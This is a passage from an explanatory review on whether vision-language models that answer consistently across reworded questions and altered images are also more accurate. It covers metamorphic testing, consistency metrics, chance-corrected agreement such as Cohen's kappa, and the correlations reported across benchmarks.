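# Does Consistency Predict Accuracy in Visual Question Answering?

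## What does it mean to answer consistently, and why might it show that a model is right?

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question about an image. Small changes to the input can alter a model's answer. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, showed a picture to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, and asked "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" The model answered "yes", but its answer became "no" when they slid the picture two pixels to the left, a change a person can barely see. It also answered "no" when they used the original picture and asked "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?" The model's probability for its answer varied widely from one small shift to another, so the changes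 in its answer were more than slight movements between two nearly equal options.

Researchers normally grade these models on a benchmark, a fixed set of images and questions with an answer key. Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly. On multiple-choice questions, the model has to pick the right option. VQA v2, a widely used benchmark, has ten people's answers to every question. Under the scoring rule in *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a model's answer earns full marks if at least three of the ten people gave it, and partial marks if one or two did. Both methods need a key that people have already written. There is no such key when a blind person photographs a tin and asks a model what is inside, or when a company runs a model over a million new documents.

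### Checking answers without a key

The butterfly case suggests a way to detect some errors without looking at the picture. Both wordings and both positions of the picture have the same correct answer, so once the model has answered both "yes" and "no", at least one of its answers is wrong.

T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed this idea for testing software in 1998 and called it metamorphic testing. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) explains it with squaring. You may not know the square of some long number, but you do know that the number and its negative must have the same square. The method saves work because an engineer can state the relation once and then apply it to millions of unlabelled inputs.

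When a model's answers disagree, at least one must be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Terragni and colleagues ran this kind of test on text-only language models in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025). They sorted 561,267 groups of related inputs by whether the model kept to the expected relation and whether its answer to the original input was right. In about 11% of the groups, the model broke the relation but answered the original input correctly, so the error was probably in its answer to the altered input.

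Agreement is harder to interpret, since a model can be wrong in the same way every time. Trusting agreement means assuming that wrong answers tend to vary. A model that counts the butterflies from the picture should reach the same count after a two-pixel shift, while a model that guesses usually has several wrong answers available and little reason to repeat the same one. This assumption is weaker for yes/no questions, which have only one wrong answer, and for models that misread the picture in a systematic way. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, illustrate the problem with two imaginary models that each answer eight versions of a question. The first model's answers are split, but its most common answer is right. The second gives the same wrong answer every time, yet ranks higher on agreement.

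### Two different claims

"Consistency predicts accuracy" can mean two things, and it's easy to slide from one to the other.

The model-level claim is that models that answer more consistently are also more accurate. If that holds, a buyer could rank competing models by consistency on the buyer's own unlabelled images. The item-level claim is that a single model is right more often on stable items than on unstable ones. An item is an image with its question, and it is stable if the model gives the same answer to every tested version of it. Rosenfeld and colleagues found this pattern in the models they tested. If it holds, a user could keep the model's answers to stable items and pass the rest to a person.

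Neither claim implies the other. Take four imaginary models that each answer 100 questions, and count as right any correct answer to the original version:

| Model | Stable items | Right among stable items | Right among unstable items | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 36 of 60 (60%) | 24 of 40 (60%) | 60 |
| B | 80 | 64 of 80 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 80 |
| C | 90 | 63 of 90 (70%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 65 |
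| D | 60 | 54 of 60 (90%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 74 |

Between A and B, the more consistent model is also the more accurate one, but within each model, an answer's stability doesn't help someone decide whether to believe it. Within C and D, stable answers are much more likely to be right than unstable ones. Yet C is both more consistent and less accurate than D because it repeats 27 wrong answers across every version, while D repeats only 6.

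### How researchers make equivalent inputs

All of this depends on equivalent inputs, or variants, which are versions of an item that differ in form but share a correct answer.

The most obvious variant is a reworded question. In *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*, Shah, Chen and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called VQA-Rephrasings. They gave people 40,504 questions from VQA v2 with the correct answers, and asked for three rewordings of each that would keep the answer the same. A second round of annotators flagged 1,320 of the 121,512 rewordings, about 1%, as ungrammatical or as asking for something else, and those were sent back for rewriting. More recent studies often use a language model to write the variants. Rosenfeld and colleagues had one reword each question ten times and translate it into eleven languages, with a request to answer in English added to each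 translation. In *Évaluation de la cohérence des modèles vision-langage*, Quan, Guinaudeau and Satoh (2026) had ChatGPT-3.5 write five rewordings per question and checked the quality by hand. For *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (2026), annotators checked logically equivalent questions and their answers against the image, fixed those with small faults and discarded those they couldn't fix.

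Changing the image is easier, because it takes only a few lines of code. Rosenfeld and colleagues shifted each image sideways by up to 16 pixels, moving the strip cut from one edge to the opposite edge. They also added or cropped a border of up to 16 pixels, shrank the image to 90% of its size, and tilted it by 30 degrees. Their 27 visual variants include some with red text such as "Answer 'Yes'" across the middle. The added text is more a distraction than an equivalent input, and they call it the least benign of the set.

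Another way to vary a multiple-choice question is to reorder its options. Quan and colleagues use a question that asks which property three objects share, with the options "sticky", "blue" and "bouncy". These options have six possible orders, and in their example the model picks "blue" in four of them and "sticky" in the other two. The comparison has to use the word, not the letter, because "blue" may be option A in one order and option C in another.

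Charts offer the cleanest case. Khanbayov and Kurban wrote a program that draws the same numbers eight times, varying features such as the plotting library (the software that does the drawing), colours, fonts and gridlines. The numbers fix the answer, so the drawings are certain to be equivalent, which can only be assumed with photographs. *Chart-RL* (2026) uses an existing set of this kind, RobustCQA, with 25 categories of altered chart. In an earlier run of Khanbayov and Kurban's experiment, a software fault silently drew every chart with the same library. That removed much of the variation, and the comparison between agreement and the model's own token probabilities as guides to correctness was reversed on all three models. They also concede that switching libraries is a less purely cosmetic change than switching palettes.

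A different method is to ask for several answers to the same unchanged input. A model can choose its words partly at random, so the same question about the same image may get different answers on different tries. Many papers call agreement between such tries "self-consistency". It measures how much the answer depends on chance, not whether the answer would stay the same if the question were reworded. Rosenfeld and colleagues generally turned the randomness off, so that a changed answer in their tests came from the changed input. Khanbayov and Kurban compared the two methods directly, using eight drawings of a chart for one and eight random tries at a single drawing for the other. They scored each method by how often a right answer showed more agreement than a wrong one. Redrawing scored 6 to 16 percentage points higher on all three models. A plausible reason is that a model that misreads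 a particular drawing will tend to misread it on every try.

### When equivalence fails

Rotation is the clearest example of a change that preserves the correct answer to some questions but not others. Turning a picture can change the answer to "Is the ball on the left blue?" but not to "Is there an elephant in the room?" Rosenfeld and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, identify which questions depend on orientation, then rotated the images through a full circle in steps of 30 degrees. Answers to the orientation-dependent questions changed much more often, as they should. But a good number of the other answers changed too, and a change in the correct answer is unlikely to explain those. Cropping can also change the correct answer by cutting off the object in question, though Rosenfeld and colleagues judge this rare at 16 pixels.

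Reworded questions are harder to check, because a rewording can shift the meaning slightly and two different answers can both be acceptable. Terragni's group checked 937 apparent violations by hand in their text-only tests and found that about 62% were real faults and the rest were false alarms. The figure doesn't carry over directly to VQA, where many benchmarks restrict the model to a few fixed answers, which makes comparison easier. But it suggests some caution about studies in which a language model writes the variants and nobody reads them, since an invalid variant penalizes a model that reads it correctly.

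Researchers can check how good a set of variants is by giving it to people. Jimenez, Russakovsky and Narasimhan (2022) did this in *CARETS* with a sample from their test suite, taking the majority answer of five workers for each question. These answers matched for 96.6% of reworded pairs, 98.8% of pairs in which only the order of the terms had changed, and 89.0% of pairs in which the second image had everything outside the relevant objects blurred, masked or cropped away. Since people's answers differed on about one in nine of these image pairs, a model that scores in the high eighties on that test may have little left to fix.

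### Early tests, 2019 to 2022

The first consistency tests for VQA went beyond equivalent inputs by asking different questions whose answers have to fit together. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) gives a text-only example in which a model answers that a sparrow is a bird and that a bird has feet, but answers "no" when asked whether a sparrow has feet. *Are Red Roses Red?* (Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh, 2019) found the same problem in answers about images. One model correctly answered "1" to "How many birds?", but then answered "no" to "Is there 1 bird?", "yes" to "Are there 2 birds?" and "no" to "Are there any birds?"

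To test this at scale, Ribeiro and colleagues wrote rules that turn a question and its answer into new yes/no questions. They checked 100 of these implied questions from VQA by showing workers the original question and answer without the image, since a valid implication can be worked out from those alone. Workers answered 99% of the implied questions and got 97% of those right, but attempted only 13% of unrelated control questions. The three VQA models did much worse. When the right answer was a number, such as 1, the rules produced a question about the next number up, such as "Are there 2 birds?" The models were consistent on between 22% and 35% of these questions, while random guessing would give 50%. The model with a module built for counting scored lowest. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect this happened because numbers were common in the training data's answers but almost absent from its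 questions.

A few months later, *Sunny and Dark Outside?!* (Ray, Sikka and colleagues, 2019) introduced the ConVQA dataset. Its larger part contains about 880,000 question-answer pairs, which a program generated from human descriptions of the objects in each image ("Is the cup white?", "Is the cup black?", "What color is cup?"). Workers removed wrong or unnatural pairs from a smaller test set. For the other part, workers wrote questions that need common sense, such as knowing that a vegetarian pizza has no pepperoni. On this part, a standard model of the time answered 60% of questions correctly but met the dataset's standard of "perfect consistency" on only 26% of the question sets.

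By that standard, a set of questions counts as perfectly consistent only if the model answers every question in it correctly. The consensus score that Shah and colleagues defined for their rewordings has the same requirement. Both are reasonable goals for a model, but they can't help settle whether consistency predicts accuracy, because accuracy is already part of the score.

In CARETS, Jimenez and colleagues generated over 190,000 pairs of inputs from templates and scored self-consistency, meaning matching answers within a pair, without checking whether the answers were correct. Four of their six tests are invariance tests, in which the correct answer stays the same. The other two require the answer to change, as between "Are there any apples in this picture?" and "Are there no apples in this picture?" A model that answers "yes" to everything is perfectly consistent on yes/no invariance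 pairs but fails every pair that requires a change. *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) develops the idea of a required change for charts and calls it equivariance. If someone doubles the data behind a chart, the number a model reads off it should double too.

Early results that scored consistency separately from accuracy gave little support to the claim that more consistent models are more accurate. LXMERT, the best performer among the six models in CARETS, gave matching answers to 83.8% of reworded pairs, against 86.4% for the weaker ViLBERT, and it was the least consistent of the six on blurred and cropped images. Among the three models tested by Ribeiro and colleagues, BAN was three points more accurate than the simplest but no more consistent. Three or six models are far too few to establish a correlation or to rule one out.

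## How is consistency measured, and how much of its link with accuracy is arithmetic?

Testing more models would help, but even a correlation across fifty models could mean very little, because arithmetic alone links agreement to accuracy. A model that gets 95% of yes/no questions right can only rarely give different answers to two versions of the same question, because one of the two answers must be wrong and only 5% of its answers are. Interpreting such a correlation requires knowing what the consistency score counts and how strong the correlation would be from arithmetic alone.

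### One item, five answers

For example, a model might be given a photograph of a dog on a couch, the question "What is the dog lying on?" and four rewordings of that question. It answers "couch" to the original and "couch", "couch", "sofa" and "rug" to the rewordings. For now, two answers count as the same only if their words match, so "sofa" and "couch" are different answers.

Pairwise consistency is the share of answer pairs that match. Five answers form ten pairs, and only the three pairs among the "couch" answers match, so the score is 0.30. All-variants agreement is stricter, scoring an item 1 if all its answers match and 0 otherwise, so this item scores 0. The average over a benchmark is the share of stable items.

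A flip rate counts changed answers instead of matching ones, and papers use the name for two different quantities. The per-item rate counts an item as a flip if the answer to any rewording differs from the original answer, so the dog item scores 1. The per-variant rate is the fraction of rewordings that change the answer, so the dog item scores 0.50 because two of its four rewordings did.

The majority share is the fraction of answers that match the most common one, here 3 of 5, or 0.60. Khanbayov and Kurban use it as their main score. Rosenfeld and colleagues use answer entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of each distinct answer. Entropy grows as the answers spread out. It is zero when all the answers are the same, which is how Rosenfeld and colleagues define a stable item. Shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 give an entropy of 0.95 with natural logarithms.

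| Measure | "Sofa" and "couch" differ | "Sofa" and "couch" match |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise consistency | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| All-variants agreement | 0 | 0 |
| Flip rate per item | 1 | 1 |
| Flip rate per variant | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Majority share | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Answer entropy | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The flip rate per variant depends on which answer came from the original question. If the same five answers were rearranged so that the original question got "rug" and the rewordings got the other four, every variant would count as a flip and the rate would be 1.00. Pairwise consistency would not change.

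Khanbayov and Kurban prove that the majority share is too high when there are few variants. If a model answers yes/no questions by tossing a coin, its majority share approaches 0.50 in the long run. But in five tosses one side always comes out ahead, and the share averages 0.69. With eight tosses it averages 0.64. Pairwise consistency averages 0.50 however many tosses there are. Switching to pairwise consistency didn't change the ranking in their own comparison with token probabilities, but it could matter when one study uses three variants and another uses twenty.

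### Counting variants or counting items

The two flip rates can differ greatly, even though both are correct. When Rosenfeld and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B on NaturalBench, a set of deliberately tricky questions about ordinary photographs, about 7% of the altered images changed the answer, but 36% of the items had at least one change among their 27 alterations. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, found nearly the same rates for a newer and smaller model, Qwen3-VL-2B, on a different benchmark (7.9% of altered images and 37.6% of items).

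The two rates together also imply that the flips are bunched, with a minority of items flipping repeatedly and the majority not at all. If each of the 27 alterations had an independent 7% chance of changing the answer to any item, about 86% of the items (1 − 0.93²⁷) would flip at least once, but the measured share was 36%. This bunching makes it reasonable to talk about stable and unstable items.

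A per-item flip rate can never fall when researchers add variants, and one harsh variant can account for most of it. Rosenfeld and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship model of 2024, on 560 items. Only 14% of the alterations changed its answer, but 93% of the items flipped at least once, so almost none were stable under the all-variants rule. Red text written across the image flipped 92% of items, while no other kind of alteration flipped more than 19%. Without the text overlays, GPT-4o would have looked much like the other models. Comparing stable-item rates between studies with different sets of variants is therefore close to meaningless.

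### What counts as the same answer

Checking whether two answers match is trivial with fixed options, but free-form answers need a rule, and the choice of rule can change the measured consistency. In the right-hand column of the table, accepting "sofa" for "couch" doubles the item's pairwise consistency.

*MM-R3* (Chou, Chandhok and colleagues, 2024) compares answers by meaning, because one of its tasks asks for a two-sentence description of a place, and two such descriptions almost never match word for word. A language model turns each answer into a list of numbers, and a formula scores how similar two lists are. A pair counts as consistent if its similarity is above 0.7. Suppose "couch" and "sofa" score 0.85, and "rug" scores 0.40 with either of them. Then six of the ten pairs pass, and the item's consistency is 0.60. The paper also reports the average similarity with no threshold, which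 here is 0.715.

The threshold also introduces errors. Chou and colleagues mention that "person" and "baseball player" have a similarity of about 0.54, so a model that used both for the same figure would count as inconsistent, even though the answers don't contradict each other. Pairwise matches can also conflict. "Baseball player" might match "player", and "player" might match "person", while "baseball player" and "person" don't match. The answers then can't be sorted cleanly into groups, which both entropy and the majority share require.

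The same problem affects accuracy, since grading a free-form answer means matching it to a key. Ye, Niu and colleagues (2026) open *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* with a photograph of a jet and the question "What airline is this?" The model answers "Air France", but the key is "Airfrance", so the benchmark marks the answer wrong. They collected about 37,000 answers that official graders had rejected, from six models on six benchmarks, and gave them to a language model with the question and the key but not the image. On 570 cases that people also checked, 97.6% of the answers the language model accepted were acceptable.

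How many of the "errors" were acceptable depended on the kind of question. On ST-VQA, which asks about text in photographs, the judge accepted between 28% and 48% of the four open models' errors. On machine-written questions about charts, where most answers are numbers, it accepted at most about 4%. Ye and colleagues then made seven harmless changes to the prompt, such as asking for "a brief, exact answer" in different words. For the two models they show in detail, the official mark changed on as few as 1.8% of the machine-written chart questions and as many as 29.4% of the infographic questions. Some of these changes in marks had little to do with the model's understanding. When only the text around the question changed, official scores fell by 4.7 points on average, but scores against a more complete set of reference answers rose by 0.5.

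Strict matching can create a link between consistency and accuracy through spelling alone. A model that writes "Airfrance" for one wording of a question and "Air France" for another loses both consistency and accuracy, while a model with tidier formatting loses neither. Strict matching can also weaken the link. A model that writes "Air France" every time is consistent, but its correct answer is always marked wrong if the reference answer is spelled differently.

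*From Pixels to Prompts* lists the usual rules for cleaning up answers, such as lower-casing and standardising numbers, but these don't deal with synonyms. Under the VQA v2 scoring rule, if six people wrote "couch" and four wrote "sofa", either answer earns full marks. A model could therefore answer "couch" to one variant of a question and "sofa" to the other, earn full marks on both, and still fail a consistency test that requires identical answers.

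Language models are better at recognising synonyms, but they differ in which answers they accept. *MInfoVisQA* (2026), a benchmark of infographics in many languages, compares three judges on the same saved answers from four models. GPT-5.5 gave accuracies 0.95 to 1.48 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, and the open model Qwen3.8-27B gave accuracies up to 2.41 points lower. All three judges ranked the four models in the same order. A couple of points is small compared with the gap between a good model and a bad one, but it could easily exceed the gap between two good ones.

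### Scores with correctness already inside

Scores that give credit only when a model answers a whole group of questions correctly, like those of Ray and colleagues and Shah and colleagues, have a built-in correlation with accuracy. The share of items that a model gets right on every variant can't exceed its accuracy on any single variant, so a weak model will score low even if it never changes an answer.

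Scores that mix correctness with consistency have the same defect in a milder form. Chou and colleagues combine the two with a harmonic mean. If two models both had a consistency of 60%, but one had a correctness score of 40% and the other 80%, their overall scores would be 48% and 69%. The overall score is a sensible way to rank models if you want both qualities, but it can't show whether one predicts the other.

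*Beyond Accuracy* (Wang, Zekas and colleagues, 2026) reports a consistency score both with and without accuracy in it. It tests models that can both draw images and answer questions about them. For each fact in a scene, such as the colour of a car, a judge gives one mark between 0 and 1 to the model's drawing (g) and another to its answer about a photograph (u). Agreement on that fact is 1 − |g − u|, and the accuracy-weighted version multiplies this by the average mark, (g + u)/2. MMaDA-8B, an open model that was poor at both tasks, came third of nine on unweighted agreement with 0.630, but its accuracy-weighted score was 0.144.

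Wang and colleagues also asked five students to rate a sample of these outputs. Plain agreement correlated at 0.79 with the students' ratings of consistency but only 0.39 with their ratings of correctness. The weighted score correlated at 0.57 with consistency and 0.86 with correctness. Multiplying by accuracy made the score a better measure of correctness and a worse measure of consistency, as one would expect.

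Even the plain version doesn't quite test whether the model repeats itself, because g and u both score the model against the answer key. If the car is red and the model draws it green and then calls it blue, both scores are 0 and the formula gives perfect agreement. Some of MMaDA's 0.630 may come from errors that contradict each other. Wang and colleagues call the model's pattern consistent hallucination, but the formula can't distinguish one repeated mistake from two unrelated ones.

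### How accuracy limits disagreement

Now take a score with no correctness in it, plain agreement between two variants, and see how far accuracy constrains it anyway. Let R be the share of items that a model gets right on both variants, U the share it gets right on exactly one, and D the share it gets wrong on both. These cover every case, so R + U + D = 1. Each item in U supplies one right answer out of two, so the model's mean accuracy is

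a = R + U/2.

On a yes/no question there is only one wrong answer, so two wrong answers must match. Agreement is therefore R + D. Doubling the accuracy and subtracting 1 gives

2a − 1 = (2R + U) − (R + U + D) = R − D.

R and D can't be negative, so their difference can't be larger than their sum, and agreement must be at least |2a − 1|. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) proves this for its text-only tests, but the proof doesn't depend on whether there is an image.

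At 95% accuracy, agreement can't be lower than 90%. At 60% accuracy the minimum is 20%, and at 50% it is zero. But full agreement is possible at any accuracy, because it only requires that U is zero, and R can then be anything between 0 and 1. For example, if a model always answers "yes", R is the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes".

With more than two options, a model can give different wrong answers to an item's two variants, so agreement lies between R and R + D. Minimum agreement is still 2a − 1 when accuracy is above half. Jiang and Zhai also use agreement to bound R: for any number of options, R is at least a − (1 − agreement)/2. A model with 80% accuracy and 90% agreement must therefore be right on both variants of at least 75% of the items.

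Their own experiments provide an example of the three shares. Each puzzle describes a queue of people through statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and the second variant rewords some of these as "Bob is behind Amy". On queues of 1,024 names, GPT-4.1 was right on both variants of 56.8% of the puzzles, right on exactly one variant of 32.7%, and wrong on both variants of about 10.5%. Its mean accuracy was therefore 73.1% and its agreement 67.3%, well above the minimum of 46% possible at that accuracy.

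The accuracy on each variant isn't enough to calculate these shares. GPT-5-mini scored 70% on the original puzzles and 72% on the rewritten ones. With those accuracies, the share right on both could be anything from 42% to 70%, and it was 54.6%. On about a third of the puzzles, the model was right on only one version, but the changes in the two directions nearly cancelled out. Wani and colleagues saw the same with images. When they slid the pictures sideways, 694 right answers became wrong and 618 wrong answers became right, so the loss in accuracy reflects a net change of only 76 answers.

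### What independent answers would give

The minimum is a worst case, and real models rarely sit near it. A more useful baseline is the agreement of a model whose answers to the two variants have nothing to do with each other. Suppose each answer is a fresh draw. It is right with probability a on every item, and otherwise it falls on one of the k − 1 wrong options with equal chances. Both answers are right with probability a². Both are wrong with probability (1 − a)², and two wrong answers match once in k − 1 times. The expected agreement is

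a² + (1 − a)²/(k − 1).

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses the same expression, with a separate accuracy for each model, to calculate how often two different models would agree by chance.

| Accuracy | Minimum agreement | Expected, yes/no | Expected, four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| 70% | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
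| 80% | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

If we treat the five rows as five imaginary models, the correlation between accuracy and expected agreement is 0.99 with four options and 0.96 with yes/no questions. The more accurate models agree with themselves more only because right answers all coincide and wrong ones don't. A model-level correlation of 0.9 between accuracy and agreement is therefore not, on its own, evidence of anything beyond this effect. It would be more interesting to know how far agreement is above or below the baseline, and whether that difference is related to accuracy.

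In Khanbayov and Kurban's chart experiment, each of the three models gave a deviating answer to at least one of the eight drawings on 59% to 73% of the items. Across chart types, this per-item flip rate had a correlation of −0.69 with accuracy. Independent answers could produce a correlation at least that strong. If the five imaginary models answered eight variants of each four-option question instead of two, their flip rates would have a correlation of −0.90 with accuracy. The comparison is rough, since real charts differ in difficulty and in the number of plausible answers.

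The same arithmetic applies to the item-level claim. The imaginary model with 60% accuracy and four options gives matching answers on 41.3% of items, and on 36% of items the answers match and are right. A matching answer is therefore right 87% of the time, compared with 60% for its answers in general. Matching is informative here because two independent answers provide more evidence than one. It remains an open question whether real models' answers to two variants are close to independent.

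### Same accuracy, different errors

Two hypothetical models both get 80% of four-option questions right. One gets the same 20 items out of 100 wrong on both variants, with the same wrong answer each time. Its R is 80%, its U is zero, its D is 20%, and its answers match across variants on every item.

The other makes errors independently on each variant. It is right on both variants of 64 items, on one variant of 32, and on neither variant of 4. Its two wrong answers match for about a third of those 4 items, so its agreement is about 65%.

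The model with fixed errors scores 35 points higher on consistency than the model with scattered errors, but it is no more accurate. Checking its consistency is also useless, because all of its answers are stable and 80% of them are right, the same share as without the check. The check is informative for the model with scattered errors. When that model's two answers match, they are right 98% of the time, and when they differ, the original answer is right only 46% of the time.

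An average agreement score can't show what kind of errors a model makes unless we also know the model's accuracy. We can then measure how far the agreement is from the baseline.

### Correcting for chance

The standard way to do this is Cohen's kappa, which psychologists and doctors have long used to compare two people's judgements:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

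κ is 1 for full agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance. It is 1 for the model with fixed errors and 0 for the one with scattered errors.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, applied this to vision models, calling it error consistency, to test whether image classifiers fail on the same pictures as people. They counted two observers as agreeing on a picture if both were right or both were wrong, even if their answers differed. For observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂, the agreement expected by chance is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, two people had an average κ of 0.33 with each other, while ResNet-50, a standard classifier, had a κ of only 0.07 with people. Two classifiers with quite different designs had a κ of 0.71 with each other.

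The same calculation works for a single model if its answers to two variants replace those of the two observers. It then measures whether the model gets the same items wrong under both variants, but not whether it gives the same wrong answers.

There is some evidence that the correction removes the automatic link with accuracy. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) had 45 vision models name objects from their silhouettes. Thirty-four were more accurate than the human observers, but only four of those matched the κ between people. The rank correlation between accuracy and κ was 0.38. The study measured consistency with people, not across variants, so it has no direct bearing on VQA, but it does show that high accuracy doesn't automatically produce a high κ.

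Kappa becomes unreliable at the high accuracies the best models now reach. Suppose a model gets 98 of 100 items right on each of two variants. The expected agreement in marks is already 96.1%, and κ depends entirely on how many of the two errors fall on the same items. It is 1 if both do, 0.49 if one does, and −0.02 if neither does. For a model that is right every time, κ is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. Geirhos and colleagues add that the confidence interval Cohen originally gave for κ was wrong, though many papers still use it, and they simulate independent observers to get their own.

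Chance agreement can also be defined in more than one sensible way. Jiang and Zhai calculate it from how often a model answers "yes", without using the answer key. In one version of their puzzles, GPT-4.1 answered "yes" 78% of the time, although half the correct answers were "no". Two independent answers with that bias would match about 66% of the time (0.78² + 0.22²), whatever the questions were. Correcting for chance in this way reveals agreement that comes from a bias toward one answer. Qwen3.5-9B gave matching answers on 57% of the puzzles about who is in front of whom, but its average κ was 0.00.

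The two chance baselines can give very different results for the same answers. For a perfect model on a balanced set of yes/no questions, expected agreement is 100% under the baseline built from accuracy, which leaves κ undefined, but 50% under the baseline built from answer frequencies, which gives a κ of 1. Readers therefore can't interpret a paper's "chance-corrected consistency" unless it names the baseline.

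Beyond yes/no questions, the baseline also assumes that wrong answers spread evenly over the options, which they usually don't. If a model with 60% accuracy and four options puts all its errors on one tempting option per question, two independent answers match 52% of the time, rather than the 41% expected from an even spread. A researcher using the even-spread formula would then report a κ of 0.18, although the answers are independent. Khanbayov and Kurban found that, on charts where the model's most common answer was wrong, that answer typically made up two-thirds to three-quarters of its wrong answers. Those charts are a biased sample, since a wrong answer can be the most common one only if the model gives it often, but an even spread describes them poorly.

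A κ above zero can also arise because some questions are harder than others, even if the model has no fixed misreading that makes it repeat its mistakes. For example, a model might always get the easy half of a four-option test right and get the other half right 60% of the time, with a fresh draw for each variant. Its accuracy is 80% and its agreement is 71%, against a baseline of 65%, which gives a κ of about 0.15. None of its errors are stable, so the extra agreement comes entirely from the difference in difficulty, and any real benchmark has harder and easier questions.

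## Are more consistent models more accurate across benchmarks?

In most tests of vision-language models, the more consistent models are also more accurate, often with a correlation above 0.8. But much of this correlation comes from the arithmetic link between accuracy and agreement, and among good models little may remain after correcting for it.

### The correlations

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Tapestry of Consistency in Large Vision-Language Models*, built ConBench, a benchmark of 1,000 images. They asked 14 models about each fact using a yes/no question, a multiple-choice question and a question with a short free-form answer. They also had each model describe the image, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer fitted the model's own description. The more accurate models gave answers that fitted their descriptions more often, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 depending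 on the question format.

The scores in their tables don't reproduce all of these figures. The correlation computed from them is about 0.92 for multiple-choice questions and 0.93 for free-form ones, but only about 0.4 for yes/no questions. Most of the shortfall is due to one model, MiniGemini-34B, which has the lowest yes/no accuracy of the 14 models but the second-highest agreement with its descriptions. Without it, the yes/no correlation is about 0.8.

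Agreement with a description also differs from correctness. GPT-4o got about 53% of the free-form questions right, but 66% of its free-form answers fitted its description, so at least 13% of its answers fitted the description but were marked wrong by the benchmark. Some of these may be misreadings that the model repeated, and others may be acceptable answers that strict matching rejected, or mistakes by the judge.

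Gu, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs*, designed a consistency score for cases with no answer key. They give the model a multiple-choice question, then ask a yes-or-no question about each option separately. A consistent model should answer "yes" to the option it picked and "no" to all the others. Suppose it picks option B with a probability of 0.8, then answers "yes" to B with a probability of 0.9 and "yes" to C with a probability of 0.5. The geometric mean of 0.9 ("yes" to B) and 0.5 ("no" to C) is 0.67, and the geometric mean of that and 0.8 gives a final score of 0.73. If the probability of "yes" to C had been only 0.1, the score would have been 0.85. Because the score uses probabilities, it mixes consistency with confidence, and a model that answers consistently but with low probabilities gets a low score.

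Gu and colleagues tested 11 open models on six sets of questions. The correlation between their consistency score and accuracy ranged from 0.54 to 0.92. They put more weight on the score's correlation with a measure that combines accuracy on multiple-choice questions and on the separate yes/no questions, which ranged from 0.84 to 0.97. Part of this correlation comes from how the two measures are defined, because a model that says "yes" to several options at once loses marks on both.

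Chou and colleagues concluded that more accurate models are not necessarily more consistent, but they didn't report a correlation. In their results for nine models, the correlation between consistency and accuracy is 0.73 for reworded questions and 0.80 for photographs redrawn in other styles, such as a mosaic. On their third task, where the model must guess what object is hidden behind a coloured patch, the correlation is only 0.12. BLIP-2, an older open model, gave matching answers in 82% of pairs on that task, but only 28% of its answers were right. When people tried a sample of this task, 95% of their answer pairs matched and 66% of their answers were right. There is often an obvious guess for a hidden object, and both people and models can make that guess every time even when it is wrong.

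van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, gave 15 models the same questions as text, as a picture of the text, and as a mixture of the two. They counted a model as consistent on a question if all three answers matched, and they left out questions that the model couldn't transcribe perfectly from the picture. Average consistency over four sets of questions ranged from 6.6% to 90.7%. They correlated this with how similarly each open model represents matching words and pictures internally, not with accuracy. But the supplement to *Same Content, Different Answers* lists both consistency and accuracy for every model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the correlation between them is 0.99. This is some way from ordinary VQA, since the pictures contain nothing but text.

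| Test | Models | Correlation with accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, lowest of three formats | 14 | 0.87 | 0.63 to 0.96 |
| Zhang and colleagues, highest of three formats | 14 | 0.95 | 0.85 to 0.98 |
| Gu and colleagues, NegBench (COCO images) | 11 | 0.83 | 0.45 to 0.95 |
| Gu and colleagues, NegBench (VOC2007 images) | 11 | 0.92 | 0.71 to 0.98 |
| Gu and colleagues, ConBench | 11 | 0.55 | −0.07 to 0.87 |
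| Gu and colleagues, MMMU | 11 | 0.54 | −0.09 to 0.86 |
| Gu and colleagues, NaturalBench | 11 | 0.89 | 0.61 to 0.97 |
| Gu and colleagues, NatConBench | 11 | 0.84 | 0.48 to 0.96 |
| Chou and colleagues, reworded questions | 9 | 0.73 | 0.13 to 0.94 |
| Chou and colleagues, restyled images | 9 | 0.80 | 0.29 to 0.96 |
| Chou and colleagues, hidden objects | 9 | 0.12 | −0.59 to 0.73 |
| van Sprang and colleagues, MMLU | 15 | 0.99 | 0.96 to 1.00 |

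The intervals come from a standard formula that treats the models as independent. This assumption is generous, yet three of the twelve intervals still include zero.

### What is left after subtracting chance

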